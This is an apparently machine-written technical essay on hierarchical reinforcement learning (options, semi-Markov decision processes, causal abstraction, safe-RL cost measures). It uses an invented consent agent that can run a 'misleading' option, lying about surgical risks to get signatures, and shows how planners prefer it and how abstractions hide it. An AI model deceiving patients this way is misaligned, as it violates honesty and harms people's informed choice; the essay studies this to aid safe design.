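# Options, semi-Markov decision processes and values about how actions are carried out

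## Options and semi-Markov decision processes

Hierarchical reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent makes decisions on more than one time scale. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent chooses one small action at a time and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A hierarchical agent also chooses among longer courses of action, called *options*, such as opening a door or travelling to a city. Each option has its own routine for choosing the small actions. Standard methods evaluate an option by the reward it brought in, the time it took and the situation it ended in.

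That is enough for many tasks, but it is less clear that it is enough when people care how the agent does the job. For example, an agent may have to obtain a patient's signature on a consent form before an operation. It can explain the operation and its risks, answer questions and wait for a decision, or it can play down the risks and hurry the patient along. Both approaches may end with a signed form, and whether an agent that plans and learns over whole options can tell them apart depends on the details of the formalism.

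Medical bodies distinguish informed consent from a signed form. In *Informed Consent* (2023), its guidance for clinical trials, the US drug regulator, the FDA, calls it a mistake to equate the two. It says consent involves adequate information, help with understanding it, a chance to ask questions and think, and voluntary agreement, and that the exchange of information continues after the signature. The American Medical Association (AMA) takes a similar view in *Informed Consent* (2024), its ethics opinion on treatment. It says the physician should assess whether the patient can make an independent, voluntary decision, present the relevant information accurately, and document the conversation. Any consent form goes into the record as evidence of that conversation.

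### States, actions and values

The base model is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which time runs in discrete steps. At step $t$ the agent observes the state $s_t$, the model's description of the current situation, and picks a primitive action $a_t$, which lasts one step. One step later the environment produces a numerical reward $r_{t+1}$ and a new state $s_{t+1}$. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. For the consent agent, a primitive action might be one sentence spoken to the patient, and the state might include whether the form is signed.

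A policy $\pi$ is a rule for acting: $\pi(s,a)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The agent tries to maximise the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, delaying a reward by ten steps reduces its weight by about 65%. The value of a state under a policy, $V^\pi(s)$, is the expected return when the agent starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$.

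Values obey a consistency condition, the Bellman equation. Write $r^a_s$ for the expected reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $p^a_{ss'}$ for the probability that the action leads to $s'$. Then

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(s,a)\Big[r^a_s + \gamma \sum_{s'} p^a_{ss'} V^\pi(s')\Big].$$

In words, a state's value is the average reward from the next step plus the average discounted value of the state that follows. Replacing the average over actions with a maximum gives the equation for the best achievable values. In this literature, planning means using a model of the environment to solve such equations.

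### The option triple

Nothing in an MDP lasts longer than one step. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, looked for the smallest extension of the framework that would admit courses of action of varying length. Their answer was the option, a triple $\langle \mathcal{I}, \pi, \beta \rangle$:

- The initiation set $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of states in which the option may start.
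- The inner policy $\pi$ picks primitive actions while the option is running.
- The termination condition $\beta$ gives, for each state, the probability that the option stops on arriving there.

Their example is an option for opening a door. It may start wherever there is a door, its inner policy is to reach for, grasp and turn the knob, and it stops once the door is open. An option for getting the signature would have the same three parts. It may start when the patient is present and the form is unsigned, its inner policy determines what to say next, and it stops when the patient signs or refuses.

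A higher-level policy, the planner, selects an option whose initiation set contains the current state. The option's inner policy then picks a primitive action, the environment moves to a new state, and the option stops there with probability $\beta$. If it doesn't stop, the inner policy picks another action, and the process repeats. The planner chooses again only when the option stops, which is called the option boundary. A primitive action can be treated as an option that always stops after one step, so a planner can choose from both single actions and long routines.

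The inner policy and stopping rule of a *Markov* option depend only on the current state. Those of a *semi-Markov* option may depend on everything that has happened since the option began, but not on anything earlier. Sutton and colleagues wanted semi-Markov options partly for timeouts, which require the stopping rule to depend on how long the option has been running.

Recent work still uses this definition. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, adopts it as its main formalism, and *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) uses the same triple. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) also uses the triple and adds a separate estimate of the probability that a whole option runs safely.

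### Why options turn an MDP into a semi-Markov decision process

A semi-Markov decision process, or SMDP, is a decision problem whose actions take varying amounts of time. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each pair of state and action, an expected total discounted reward and a joint probability distribution over the next state and the time taken to reach it. Operations researchers had worked out how to plan in SMDPs well before options existed.

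Sutton and colleagues show in Theorem 1 that, for any MDP and any set of options defined on it, the decision process that selects only among those options and runs each one to termination is an SMDP.

In the proof, the states of the SMDP are those of the MDP, and its actions are the options. The proof must show that an option's reward, end state and duration have well-defined probabilities given only the option and the state in which it started. Suppose an option starts in $s$. The inner policy fixes the probability of each primitive action, the MDP fixes the probability of each next state and reward, and the stopping rule fixes the probability of stopping at each step. These probabilities can depend on what has happened since $s$ but not on anything earlier, so one can average over every path the option might take and get a single expected reward and a single distribution over end states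 and durations. The individual paths are needed to compute these quantities but are not part of the resulting SMDP.

The theorem requires a fixed set of options, because changing an option's inner policy changes the rewards and end states it produces, and so changes the SMDP. It also requires each option to run to its end, which Klissarov and colleagues call "call-and-return" execution. They note that the SMDP view no longer applies once the agent may interrupt an option or blend several of them to pick an action. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, treat running to termination as a design choice, which an engineer can make differently for collecting experience and for deployment.

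### The option model

To plan with an option, the planner needs a prediction of what the option will do. SMDP theory already had the right form for one. The option model has two parts. The reward part is the expected discounted reward from start to finish, where $k$ is the random number of steps the option lasts:

$$r^o_s = \mathbb{E}\big[r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \cdots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k}\big]$$

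The other part predicts where the option ends. If $p(s',k)$ is the probability that option $o$, started in $s$, ends in $s'$ after exactly $k$ steps, then

$$p^o_{ss'} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} p(s',k)\,\gamma^k.$$

This is a probability discounted for delay, so an end state that is certain but many steps away gets a small number, much as an unlikely one does.

Some invented figures for the signature option illustrate this. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and each step gives a reward of $-1$ to account for the agent's time. The patient signs after three steps with probability 0.5, signs after five steps with probability 0.3, and refuses after four steps with probability 0.2. The entry for "signed" is $0.5 \times 0.9^3 + 0.3 \times 0.9^5$, or about 0.54, compared with an undiscounted probability of 0.8. The entry for "refused" is $0.2 \times 0.9^4$, or about 0.13. The reward part is about $-3.27$. These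 three numbers are the complete model of the option from that starting state.

With such a model for every option, the Bellman equation carries over almost unchanged. Write $\mu(s,o)$ for the probability that the planner picks option $o$ in state $s$:

$$V^\mu(s) = \sum_o \mu(s,o)\Big[r^o_s + \sum_{s'} p^o_{ss'} V^\mu(s')\Big]$$

The equation has no separate $\gamma$ because the end-state predictions already include it. In each state, the best planner for a given set of options chooses the one with the largest bracketed sum. If the consent agent's expected future return is 10 after a signed form and 0 after a refusal, the sum for the signature option is $-3.27 + 5.42$, or about 2.15, and the planner runs that option if no other available option has a larger sum.

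Murphy's textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that once the options are in place, all the standard methods of reinforcement learning apply to them. Sutton and colleagues point out that a plan made from options may fall short of the best possible behaviour in primitive actions, because the set of options is limited. But if the option models are correct, the agent is guaranteed to achieve, in expectation, exactly the value it planned for. This guarantee covers only reward, which is all the values measure.

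### Why planners want options

Sutton and colleagues show the gain in a gridworld, a toy environment made of cells. Walls divide the grid into four rooms, and a one-cell hallway connects each room to each of its two neighbours. The agent has four primitive actions (up, down, left and right). Each moves it in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and in one of the other three directions otherwise, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. There are also eight built-in options, two per room, one for each of the room's hallways. A hallway option can start anywhere in its room. It follows a shortest path to its target hallway, avoiding the other hallway as far as it can, and stops when the agent leaves the room.

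The planning method, value iteration, starts from a guess at every state's value, here zero everywhere except at the goal, and repeatedly recomputes each value from the current values of the states that could follow. When the goal is one of the hallways and the planner has only primitive actions, correct values spread outward from the goal by one cell per round, so most of the grid still has its initial value of zero after two rounds. With hallway options instead of primitive actions, every cell in the two rooms next to the goal has an accurate value after one round. After two rounds, every cell in the grid does, and the planner has a complete optimal policy. Each round also takes less computation, because the planner compares two options in each cell instead of four actions, and each option has two possible end states, while each action has four.

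A goal in a hallway favors the hallway options, so Sutton and colleagues also tested a goal in the middle of a room. The hallway options alone cannot solve this task, because none of them ends at the goal. Given both the options and the primitive actions, the planner spread values cell by cell for two rounds, until they reached a hallway, and then room by room. By the fourth round, it had closely approximated the values everywhere. With primitive actions alone, only cells within three steps of the goal would have had nonzero values by then.

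Options do not always speed up planning. Sutton and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding options slowed value iteration because the initial value estimates were too optimistic. But for long tasks, Klissarov and colleagues note that options can shorten the planning horizon from hundreds of primitive steps to a handful of decisions.

The saving comes from the detail that an option's model omits. The model of a hallway option omits the cells the agent crosses on its way to the door, and in the gridworld nobody minds which cells those are. Klissarov and colleagues list this as a benefit of hierarchy called modularity, meaning that an agent can reuse the solution to a subtask "without concern for exactly how it was solved".

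### Manner constraints and the boundary record

With consent, somebody does mind what happens on the way. A *manner constraint* is a requirement on how the agent carries out an option, as distinct from what the option brings about. The difference is easy to put formally. One run of an option produces a history

$$s_t, a_t, r_{t+1}, s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}, \ldots, r_{t+k}, s_{t+k}.$$

A requirement on the outcome, such as "the form is signed", is a condition on the last state alone. A manner constraint is a condition on the history, such as "the agent says nothing false about the risks before the patient signs" or "the agent answers the patient's questions before asking for a decision". Two runs with the same first and last states can differ in whether they satisfy a manner constraint.

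In economics, Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, uses the related term "process significance" for preferences that are sensitive to how a choice comes about, including who makes it. Sen argues that a suitably formulated theory of maximising behaviour can accommodate such preferences, though the usual regularities of rational choice then need significant changes. So an agent that maximises reward can also care about how an action is carried out, if the description of the alternatives includes that information.

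For an agent that learns over options, that description is quite short. The standard method is SMDP Q-learning, which keeps an estimate $Q(s,o)$ of the value of starting option $o$ in state $s$ and corrects it each time an option ends:

$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow Q(s,o) + \alpha\Big[r + \gamma^k \max_{o'} Q(s',o') - Q(s,o)\Big]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the maximum is over the options available in $s'$. The update uses five items from the run, together called the *boundary record*: the start state $s$, the option $o$, the total discounted reward $r$, the duration $k$ and the end state $s'$. The standard way to learn an option model uses the same five items, averaged over many runs of the option to its end. The record doesn't list what the agent did or said, so anything that happened during the run can affect learning only by changing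 one of the five items.

Sutton and colleagues write that SMDP theory treats extended actions as "indivisible and unknown units", and that SMDP learning methods go straight from the start of an option to its end, "ignoring what happens along the way". They regarded this as a limitation of the older theory that options could overcome. Unlike an action in a bare SMDP, an option has an inner policy that one can examine and change, and its steps are ordinary steps of the underlying MDP. Much of their paper therefore presents methods for interrupting an option early, learning from its individual steps and training its inner policy on a subgoal. They developed all three to make agents learn faster or collect more reward.

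## What the option-level description keeps and what it drops

Suppose the consent agent has two options for getting the signature. The candid option explains the operation and its risks accurately, then asks for a decision. It takes 3 steps, and the patient signs with probability 0.6. The misleading option opens with a false statement about the risks. It takes 2 steps, and the patient signs with probability 0.9. The expected future return is 10 if the patient signs and 0 if the patient refuses. The discount factor is 0.9, and for now the agent receives no reward during the conversation. These invented figures are enough to work out what a planner would do.

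Each option's value is the probability of a signature, discounted for the time it takes, times 10:

$$\text{candid: } 0.6 \times 0.9^3 \times 10 = 4.374 \qquad \text{misleading: } 0.9 \times 0.9^2 \times 10 = 7.29$$

The planner picks the misleading option, whose advantage of 2.916 comes mostly from persuading more patients and only a little from being faster. The misleading option would be worth 6.561 if it took 3 steps and still succeeded with probability 0.9, but 4.86 if it took 2 steps and persuaded no more patients than the candid option.

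The planner has made no error. Its option models are accurate, and the agent will collect, on average, the return it planned for. The agent misleads patients because its reward does not penalize doing so.

### Charging for the false statement

The obvious repair is to change the reward function so that it penalizes the agent by $c$ when it makes a false statement. In this example the false statement comes on the first step, where rewards are undiscounted, so the reward part of the misleading option's model goes from 0 to $-c$ and the option's value becomes $7.29 - c$. The candid option is better once $c$ exceeds 2.916. At $c = 4$ the misleading option has value 3.29 and the planner chooses the candid one, although it never receives a transcript of either conversation.

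The exact threshold depends on when the false statement is made and how much the agent stands to gain. A false statement on the second step would reduce the option's value by only $0.9c$, measured from the option's start, so the charge would have to exceed 3.24. The threshold grows in proportion to the gain, so if a signature were worth 100, the charge would have to exceed 29.16.

The reward that the planner receives for an option is a discounted sum with one term for every primitive action in the run, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent textbook, also defines it. If the reward function penalizes something the agent does halfway through an option, the total includes that penalty, discounted according to the number of steps before it. A constraint on how an action is carried out therefore counts at the option level, provided that the reward function can penalize violations. In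 an MDP the reward depends on the current state and action, so a false statement, for example, can be penalized only if those two are enough to identify it as false. People sometimes say that options hide everything that happens inside them, which is wrong about reward. Sutton and colleagues encourage this view a little when they write that, in SMDP learning, each option is an "indivisible, opaque unit".

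The planner does lose the breakdown of an option's total reward. A third option could be entirely honest, take 2 steps, succeed with probability 0.9 and spend 4 on an interpreter at the first step. At $c = 4$ its model is identical to the misleading option's, so the planner is indifferent between them. This is correct for an agent that maximises total reward, because the reward function subtracts the same amount for the lie as for the interpreter. If a lie should not be exchangeable for an interpreter's fee, the planner also needs another quantity, such as the worst possible run or the probability that a whole run stays within the rules. Ascari and colleagues estimate that probability.

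### An option that misleads half the time

So far the planner has had one honest option and one dishonest option to choose between. An option that came out of a training process may well be both. Suppose the agent has a single option for getting the signature, and its inner policy in effect tosses a fair coin at the start, behaving like the candid option on heads and like the misleading one on tails. Its value is the average of the two:

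$$\tfrac12 (4.374) + \tfrac12 (7.29 - c) = 5.832 - \tfrac{c}{2}$$

The only alternative is to walk away, which is worth 0.

At $c = 4$ the mixed option is worth 3.832. A candid conversation would be worth 4.374 and a misleading one 3.29, so every misleading conversation is a mistake under the reward function. But the planner can only run the option or not, and since 3.832 is better than nothing, it runs the option and misleads half the patients. It continues until $c$ passes 11.664, four times the value of $c$ that was enough to prevent misleading conversations when the planner could choose between the two kinds. Above 11.664 it stops asking for signatures altogether, so the candid conversations end too.

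Sutton and colleagues point out this limit on planning with a fixed set of options. Klissarov and colleagues give a mechanical example. A robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors doesn't have to learn the motor control, but if a door is stuck and needs an unusual push and jiggle, the skill may fail and the robot has nothing else to try. That failure is easy to notice because the door stays shut, whereas the mixed signature option completes its task and the only sign of a problem is that the value is 0.542 lower than it could be.

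One way around the problem is to let the planner choose primitive actions as well. It can then put together the candid conversation one sentence at a time, but it has to do the long-horizon planning that options were supposed to make unnecessary. Another is for the designer to retrain the inner policy, which chooses what to say and so can use the information that a lie carries a penalty of 4.

A more detailed start state also helps, up to a point. Suppose the option misleads anxious patients and is candid with calm ones, instead of tossing a coin, and that half the patients are anxious and $c = 8$. If the state doesn't record anxiety, the option is worth 1.832 and the planner runs it with everyone. If it does, the option is worth 4.374 with calm patients and $-0.71$ with anxious ones, so the planner runs it only with calm patients. This raises the average value to 2.187 and ends the lying,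 but anxious patients still don't get a candid conversation, because the agent has no option that provides one.

### When misleading has the same effects

In a variant of the example, misleading the patient gains the agent nothing. The misleading option takes 3 steps, the patient signs with probability 0.6, and the false statement carries no penalty. Perhaps the patient ignores what the agent says about the risks and decides based on a relative's advice.

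Each run of either option now gives the learner the same start state, a total reward of 0, a duration of 3 steps, and an end state that is "signed" with probability 0.6 and "refused" otherwise. Only the option's name differs. After each run, SMDP Q-learning moves its estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the target $r + \gamma^k \max_{o'} Q(s',o')$. The target is $0 + 0.9^3 \times 10 = 7.29$ after a signature and 0 after a refusal. (The first misleading option also has a value of 7.29, but this is a coincidence.) With a step size $\alpha$ of 0.1 and an initial estimate of 0, one signature raises the estimate to 0.729 and a refusal then lowers it to about 0.656. The calculation is the same for both options, so if they had the same sequence of signatures and refusals, their estimates would be identical.

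In practice the sequences differ by chance, so one option looks better than the other for a while. Sutton and colleagues note that the estimates converge to the true option values under conditions similar to those for ordinary Q-learning. Both options have a true value of 4.374, so the two estimates move closer together with more experience. Once they agree, a planner that breaks ties at random misleads about half its patients, and further learning doesn't change this.

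Planning from models gives the same result, because the planner's Bellman equation depends on an option only through the two parts of its model. Two options with equal models in a state have equal values there, even if their inner policies differ.

The model omits slightly more than the boundary record does. The record gives the duration of each run, whereas the model combines duration and probability in a single discounted number. For example, an option might succeed with probability 0.6 regardless of its length, and end after 2 steps in 9 runs out of 19 and after 4 steps in the other 10. The average of $0.9^k$ over those runs is 0.729, exactly the discount for a run of 3 steps, so this option has the same model as the candid one, which always takes 3 steps. If the hospital required the conversation to last at least 3 steps, to give the patient time to think, anyone with the boundary records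 could check whether a run complied. But a planner working from the models could not tell the candid option, which always complies, from the other, which breaks the rule almost half the time.

Because the two options have different names, an engineer who has read through the misleading one can delete it, which is a sensible safeguard when the options are few and hand-written. But the engineer knows it is misleading from reading it, and learning adds nothing to that knowledge. Names don't help with the mixed option, because its honest and dishonest runs produce exactly the same record.

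One objection is that lies usually have effects. For example, the patient may find out and lose trust in the hospital. If the end state includes such effects, the two options have different records, and a learning algorithm can distinguish them. When the effects are equal, someone who objects to lying only because of its consequences may have little to worry about. The problem remains for someone who thinks the agent wrongs the patient by lying even if nothing measurable comes of it, which is how informed consent is usually understood.

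### A test for any value over histories

The argument doesn't depend on lying or on these numbers. Let $h$ be the history of one run of an option and $b(h)$ its boundary record. Let $f(h)$ be anything one might care about in the history, for instance 1 if the agent said nothing false and 0 if it did. Then $f$ can be calculated from the record if and only if

$$f(h) = f(h') \quad \text{whenever} \quad b(h) = b(h').$$

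If the condition holds, each record has a single value of $f$, which one can look up. If it fails, at least two histories have the same record but different values of $f$. A rule that uses only the record must give both histories the same answer, so its error on at least one of them is at least half the difference between their values.

*Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (Hutter, 2014) calls functions that pass this kind of test *$\phi$-uniform*, where $\phi$ is a map that reduces each complete history of an agent's observations, rewards and actions to one of a small number of states. A function is $\phi$-uniform if it has the same value for all histories that $\phi$ maps to the same state. The boundary record is the same sort of reduction, applied to one run of an option.

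Hutter also proves conditions under which an agent that wants reward loses none by using such a reduction. Suppose that, for every action, histories with the same reduced state give the same probabilities for the next reduced state and reward. Then the best policy for the reduced process is also the best policy for the original one, and the values are equal. Hutter's main results relax this condition considerably. Even if the reduced process isn't an MDP, an agent can find a nearly optimal policy by solving an associated MDP on the reduced states, as long as the solution to the original problem is approximately a function of those states.

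These results support abstraction, but the values in them are sums of reward. In the equal-effects example, honest and dishonest runs of the same length have the same expected reward, so an agent can completely lose track of its lies and still expect the same reward.

Applying the test to single runs gives different answers for what look like similar requirements:

| Requirement | Rewards during the run | Does the record settle it? |
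|---|---|---|
| The patient signed | any | Yes, from the end state |
| The conversation lasted at least 3 steps | any | Yes, from the duration |
| The agent said nothing false | a false statement costs 4, all else is free | Yes, from the total reward |
| The agent said nothing false | a false statement costs 4, and so does an interpreter | No, a total of $-4$ fits either |
| The agent said nothing false | none | No |

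The fourth row repeats the interpreter example. The record no longer shows whether the agent lied, but the total still includes the penalty for lying. This lowers the value of options in which the agent lies, so the planner still has a reason to avoid them. Whether someone can also use the total to find out what happened depends on what else is penalized.

When the two options have equal effects, any positive penalty $c$ for misleading is enough in principle to make the candid option better, because it lowers the misleading option's value to $4.374 - c$. Learning this from experience can be slow because one run may bring 7.29 and the next nothing. With $c = 0.1$, an engineer averaging the results would need roughly 10,000 runs of each option before the difference was twice its standard error.

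If a penalty for lying seems unsuitable, the other way to pass the test is to record the lie in the end state, so that honest and dishonest runs end in different states.

### What causal abstraction guarantees

Causality researchers have a separate theory of when a coarse description is faithful to a detailed one. A coarse model can be faithful by this standard and still leave out something as important as a lie.

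A causal model consists of variables, equations that determine each variable from others plus some random noise, and a set of allowed interventions, which fix certain variables from outside. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, ask when two such models describe the same system at different levels of detail. Let $\tau$ be a function that summarises a detailed state as a coarse one, and let $\omega$ translate detailed interventions into coarse ones. The coarse model $Y$ is an *exact transformation* of the detailed model $X$ if, for every allowed intervention $i$,

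$$\tau\big(P_X^{\mathrm{do}(i)}\big) = P_Y^{\mathrm{do}(\omega(i))}.$$

The left side is the result of intervening in the detailed model and then summarising, while the right side is the result of translating the intervention and carrying it out in the coarse model. The definition also requires that every coarse intervention corresponds to some detailed one, and that if one detailed intervention extends another, its translation extends the other's translation. Someone who reasons about a series of interventions in the coarse model therefore never gets an answer that conflicts with the detailed model. Rubenstein and colleagues call this causal consistency.

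Their example of a failure is total blood cholesterol, which doctors once treated as a cause of heart disease. Trials of diets that raised it gave contradictory results. The total is the sum of LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on the heart. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount and have opposite results if one raises LDL and the other raises HDL, so "raising cholesterol" has no single effect.

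The signature example has the same structure. The detailed model has three variables: which option the agent runs (candid, misleading or none), whether it makes a false statement, and whether the patient signs. The coarse model has only two variables, whether the agent asks for a signature and whether it gets one, so it merges the candid and misleading options. With the original figures, this merger fails for the same reason as total cholesterol, because asking would have to lead to a signature with probability 0.6 and also with probability 0.9. In the equal-effects version, the probability is 0.6 for both options, and the coarse model is an exact transformation of the detailed one.

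Rubenstein and colleagues prove a general result about one step in that merger. If a variable has no effect on any other variable in the model, one can always remove it "without losing any causal content concerning the remaining variables". In the equal-effects version, the false statement is such a variable. The coarse model is therefore causally consistent with the detailed one, even though it doesn't record whether the agent lied. This is compatible with the theorem, which covers only the variables that remain.

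A companion theorem covers the mixed option, whose false statements do influence the patient. In a model without causal loops, one can also remove any variable that no allowed intervention acts on. The planner can decide whether to run the mixed option, but not how the coin lands. If the only allowed interventions are running the option and walking away, a model that treats the lie as part of the random noise is exact.

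In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) object that the definition of an exact transformation is too permissive. They construct two unrelated models that are exact transformations of each other, by allowing no intervention except doing nothing and putting all the probability on a single setting of the background conditions. They also object that $\omega$ is chosen separately from $\tau$, which can hide differences between the interventions at the two levels. They propose a series of stricter definitions. In *strong abstraction*, the summary $\tau$ itself determines how interventions translate, and the two models must agree for every detailed intervention that has a translation, whether or not anyone in the original problem could carry it out.

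That extra strictness does catch the lies in the mixed option. Forcing the agent to make the false statement changes some patients' decisions in the detailed model. The coarse model has no variable for the statement, so there the same intervention translates to doing nothing. Because the results differ, the coarse model isn't a strong abstraction.

It doesn't catch the lies in the equal-effects version, where forcing the false statement leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Even *constructive abstraction*, the most restrictive definition Beckers and Halpern give, sorts the detailed variables into groups, one for each coarse variable, and permits a leftover group that the coarse model drops. They describe abstraction as ignoring inessential differences and concede that what counts as inessential is "to some extent in the eye of the beholder". A lie without effects is causally inessential,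 but no definition of this kind could settle whether it is morally inessential.

*Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) proposes an alternative framework for causal models and argues that the objection about probabilities does not apply to it, because the framework's consistency condition does not depend on them. Whether or not that argument succeeds, the equal-effects case is unaffected. The coarse model leaves out the lie because nothing depends on it, and no special choice of probabilities is needed to hide it.

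### Near-optimal with respect to which reward?

Recent work on hierarchical reinforcement learning offers guarantees that sound more directly relevant because they concern how well the agent does. Sutton and colleagues show that a plan using options achieves its predicted value if the models are correct, but this guarantee doesn't generally extend to planning methods that also lump states together. *Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, 2025) gives conditions under which a guarantee close to it holds for such methods.

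They divide the states of the detailed MDP into blocks and build an abstract decision process with one state per block. An abstract action stands for something an option could do, such as leaving the current block for a particular neighbour. The question is when an option counts as carrying out, or *realising*, an abstract action. Their answer uses two quantities. The first is $V^o(s)$, the expected discounted reward the option collects inside the block after entering at $s$. The second is $h^o(\bar s' \mid s)$, the discounted probability of leaving for block $\bar s'$, multiplied by $1-\gamma$. The option realises the abstract action if, from every state where the agent could enter the block,

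$$(1-\gamma)\big(\tilde V - V^o(s)\big) \le \alpha \quad\text{and}\quad \tilde h(\bar s') - h^o(\bar s' \mid s) \le \beta$$

for every other block $\bar s'$. Here $\tilde V$ and $\tilde h$ are the abstract model's predictions, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are tolerances. Cipollone and colleagues intend the comparison to cover only an option's external behaviour, "regardless of the specific ground paths followed".

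Their abstract process does keep one piece of history, the block the agent came from. In one of their grid examples, an agent can reach the desired exit of a block in 11 steps if it enters at one point, but needs 21 if it enters at another. At a discount factor of 0.95, reaching the exit is worth 0.57 of its undiscounted value in the first case and 0.34 in the second. The previous block is worth remembering because it can help predict such differences, and by that standard a lie that doesn't help predict anything isn't worth remembering.

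If every abstract action has an option that realises it, then the value that the abstract plan promises exceeds the value the agent actually gets by at most

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\alpha + \frac{N\beta}{1-\bar\gamma}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of blocks and $\bar\gamma$ is the abstract discount factor. Suppose also that the abstract model is optimistic, meaning that for anything an option can do, some abstract action promises at least as much. Then the options that realise the best abstract plan are within the same distance of the best possible behaviour in the detailed MDP. The result is useful, because one can train each option separately within its own block and still have a guarantee about the whole.

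The signature example fits this framework if the blocks are "unsigned", "signed" and "refused". Cipollone and colleagues use rewards between 0 and 1, and a reward of 1 on every step after the signature adds up to 10 at a discount factor of 0.9. In the equal-effects version, both options collect no reward inside the "unsigned" block and have an $h^o$ of 0.04374 for leaving to "signed" and 0.02916 for leaving to "refused". If the abstract model predicts these values, both options realise the abstract action perfectly, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ at zero.

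RARL, the training algorithm that accompanies the theory, searches for the option that collects the most reward inside the block for each abstract action, subject to minimum values of $h^o$ for the exits. The candid and misleading options both meet these minimums and collect the same reward, so RARL doesn't favor either one.

With the original figures, the definition does distinguish the misleading option from the candid one, but for the slightly odd reason that the misleading option produces too few refusals. Its $h^o$ for "refused" is only 0.0081, so it realises the candid option's abstract action only if $\beta$ is at least 0.021.

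All of this depends on the reward function that the designer supplied. Suppose the hospital regards a false statement as a harm equivalent to 4 units of reward, but the designer never included that penalty in the reward function. By the hospital's standard, the misleading option in the equal-effects version is worth 0.374 and the candid one 4.374. By the agent's standard both are worth 4.374, so the theorem correctly implies that choosing the misleading option loses nothing, and the guarantee doesn't protect the patient. If the designer includes the penalty, it becomes part of $V^o(s)$. The same guarantee then protects the patient, because the misleading option falls 4 short of the candid one inside the block and no longer realises the same abstract action unless $\alpha$ is large enough to cover the shortfall.

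One can also start by deciding what the abstraction must preserve. In *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes*, Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues (2026) choose a property of interest, such as the risk of reaching an unsafe state, and merge states that satisfy or violate it for the same reasons. Their running example is an electric taxi that has to deliver a passenger without running out of battery. The model has 93 states on a 3-by-3 grid and about ten million on a 100-by-100 grid. An abstraction that only has to preserve the risk of running out of battery can merge many of these states, because slightly different positions may be equally risky. On several standard benchmarks, they obtained small models that still yielded near-optimal policies.

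The method currently takes a lot of computation because it requires analysing the whole MDP before merging starts, and Schmidt and colleagues present it as a step towards a practical solution. It also assumes that the detailed states contain the relevant information. An abstraction can preserve the risk of an empty battery because the taxi's state includes its battery level. The consent agent's state would likewise have to include whether it has misled the patient.

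## Costs, probabilities and worst cases for a whole option

Suppose someone can label every step of the consent conversation, with $c = 1$ if the agent says something false and $c = 0$ otherwise. The planner still needs to combine these labels into a property of the whole option. Safe reinforcement learning research includes several ways to do this, and they can rank the same two options differently.

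If an agent makes three statements during an option, each honest with probability 0.95 independently of the others, the expected number of false statements is $3 \times 0.05 = 0.15$, and the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.95^3$, or about 0.143. The two figures are close only because the agent rarely makes more than one false statement during the same option.

### From step labels to a number for the option

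The most common measure is the expected total of the labels, or expected cost. A constrained MDP is an MDP with a cost function as well as a reward function, in which the agent maximises expected reward while keeping expected cost below a limit. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain its popularity by the fact that cost has the same structure as reward, so similar methods can handle both. The expected cost of running option $o$ from state $s$ satisfies

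$$C^o(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[c(s,a) + \gamma_c\,(1-\beta(s'))\,C^o(s')\big].$$

As before, $\beta(s')$ is the probability that the option stops in $s'$. The discount factor for costs, $\gamma_c$, can differ from the one for rewards. *Hierarchical Solution of Markov Decision Processes using Macro-actions* (2013) finds the exit probabilities and expected reward of a macro-action by solving systems of linear equations with one equation per state. Computing an expected cost requires solving one more system of the same kind.

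One can instead ask how likely it is that a run contains no violation at all. Write $q(s,a)$ for the probability that a step keeps the constraint, which is just $1-c(s,a)$ when the label is certain. Then the probability that the rest of the option is clean satisfies

$$S^o(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[q(s,a)\,\big(\beta(s') + (1-\beta(s'))\,S^o(s')\big)\big].$$

A definite violation multiplies everything after it by zero, so good behaviour later in the run can't make up for it. In the example, $S^o$ is 0.95 before the last statement, 0.9025 before the second and 0.857 before the first.

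Percentile measures concern the bad runs. In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) limit either the chance that the total cost exceeds some level or the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which is the average cost over the worst runs, such as the worst tenth. Both measures depend on the whole distribution of the total cost, so a single number per state is no longer enough to calculate them.

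Under the strictest test, an option fails if any possible run breaks the constraint, however small the probability. It passes in state $s$ if every action its inner policy might take there satisfies the constraint, and if it also passes in every next state where it might continue.

These measures can rank options differently. The table compares three invented options for a conversation with three statements. The *scattered* option is the one described above. The *clustered* option makes three false statements in 5% of conversations and none in the others. The *single-slip* option makes exactly one false statement in 8% of conversations.

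| Option | Expected false statements | Chance of at least one | Average in the worst tenth of runs | Most in any run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 0.15 | 0.143 | 1.07 | 3 |
| Clustered | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Single-slip | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 1 |

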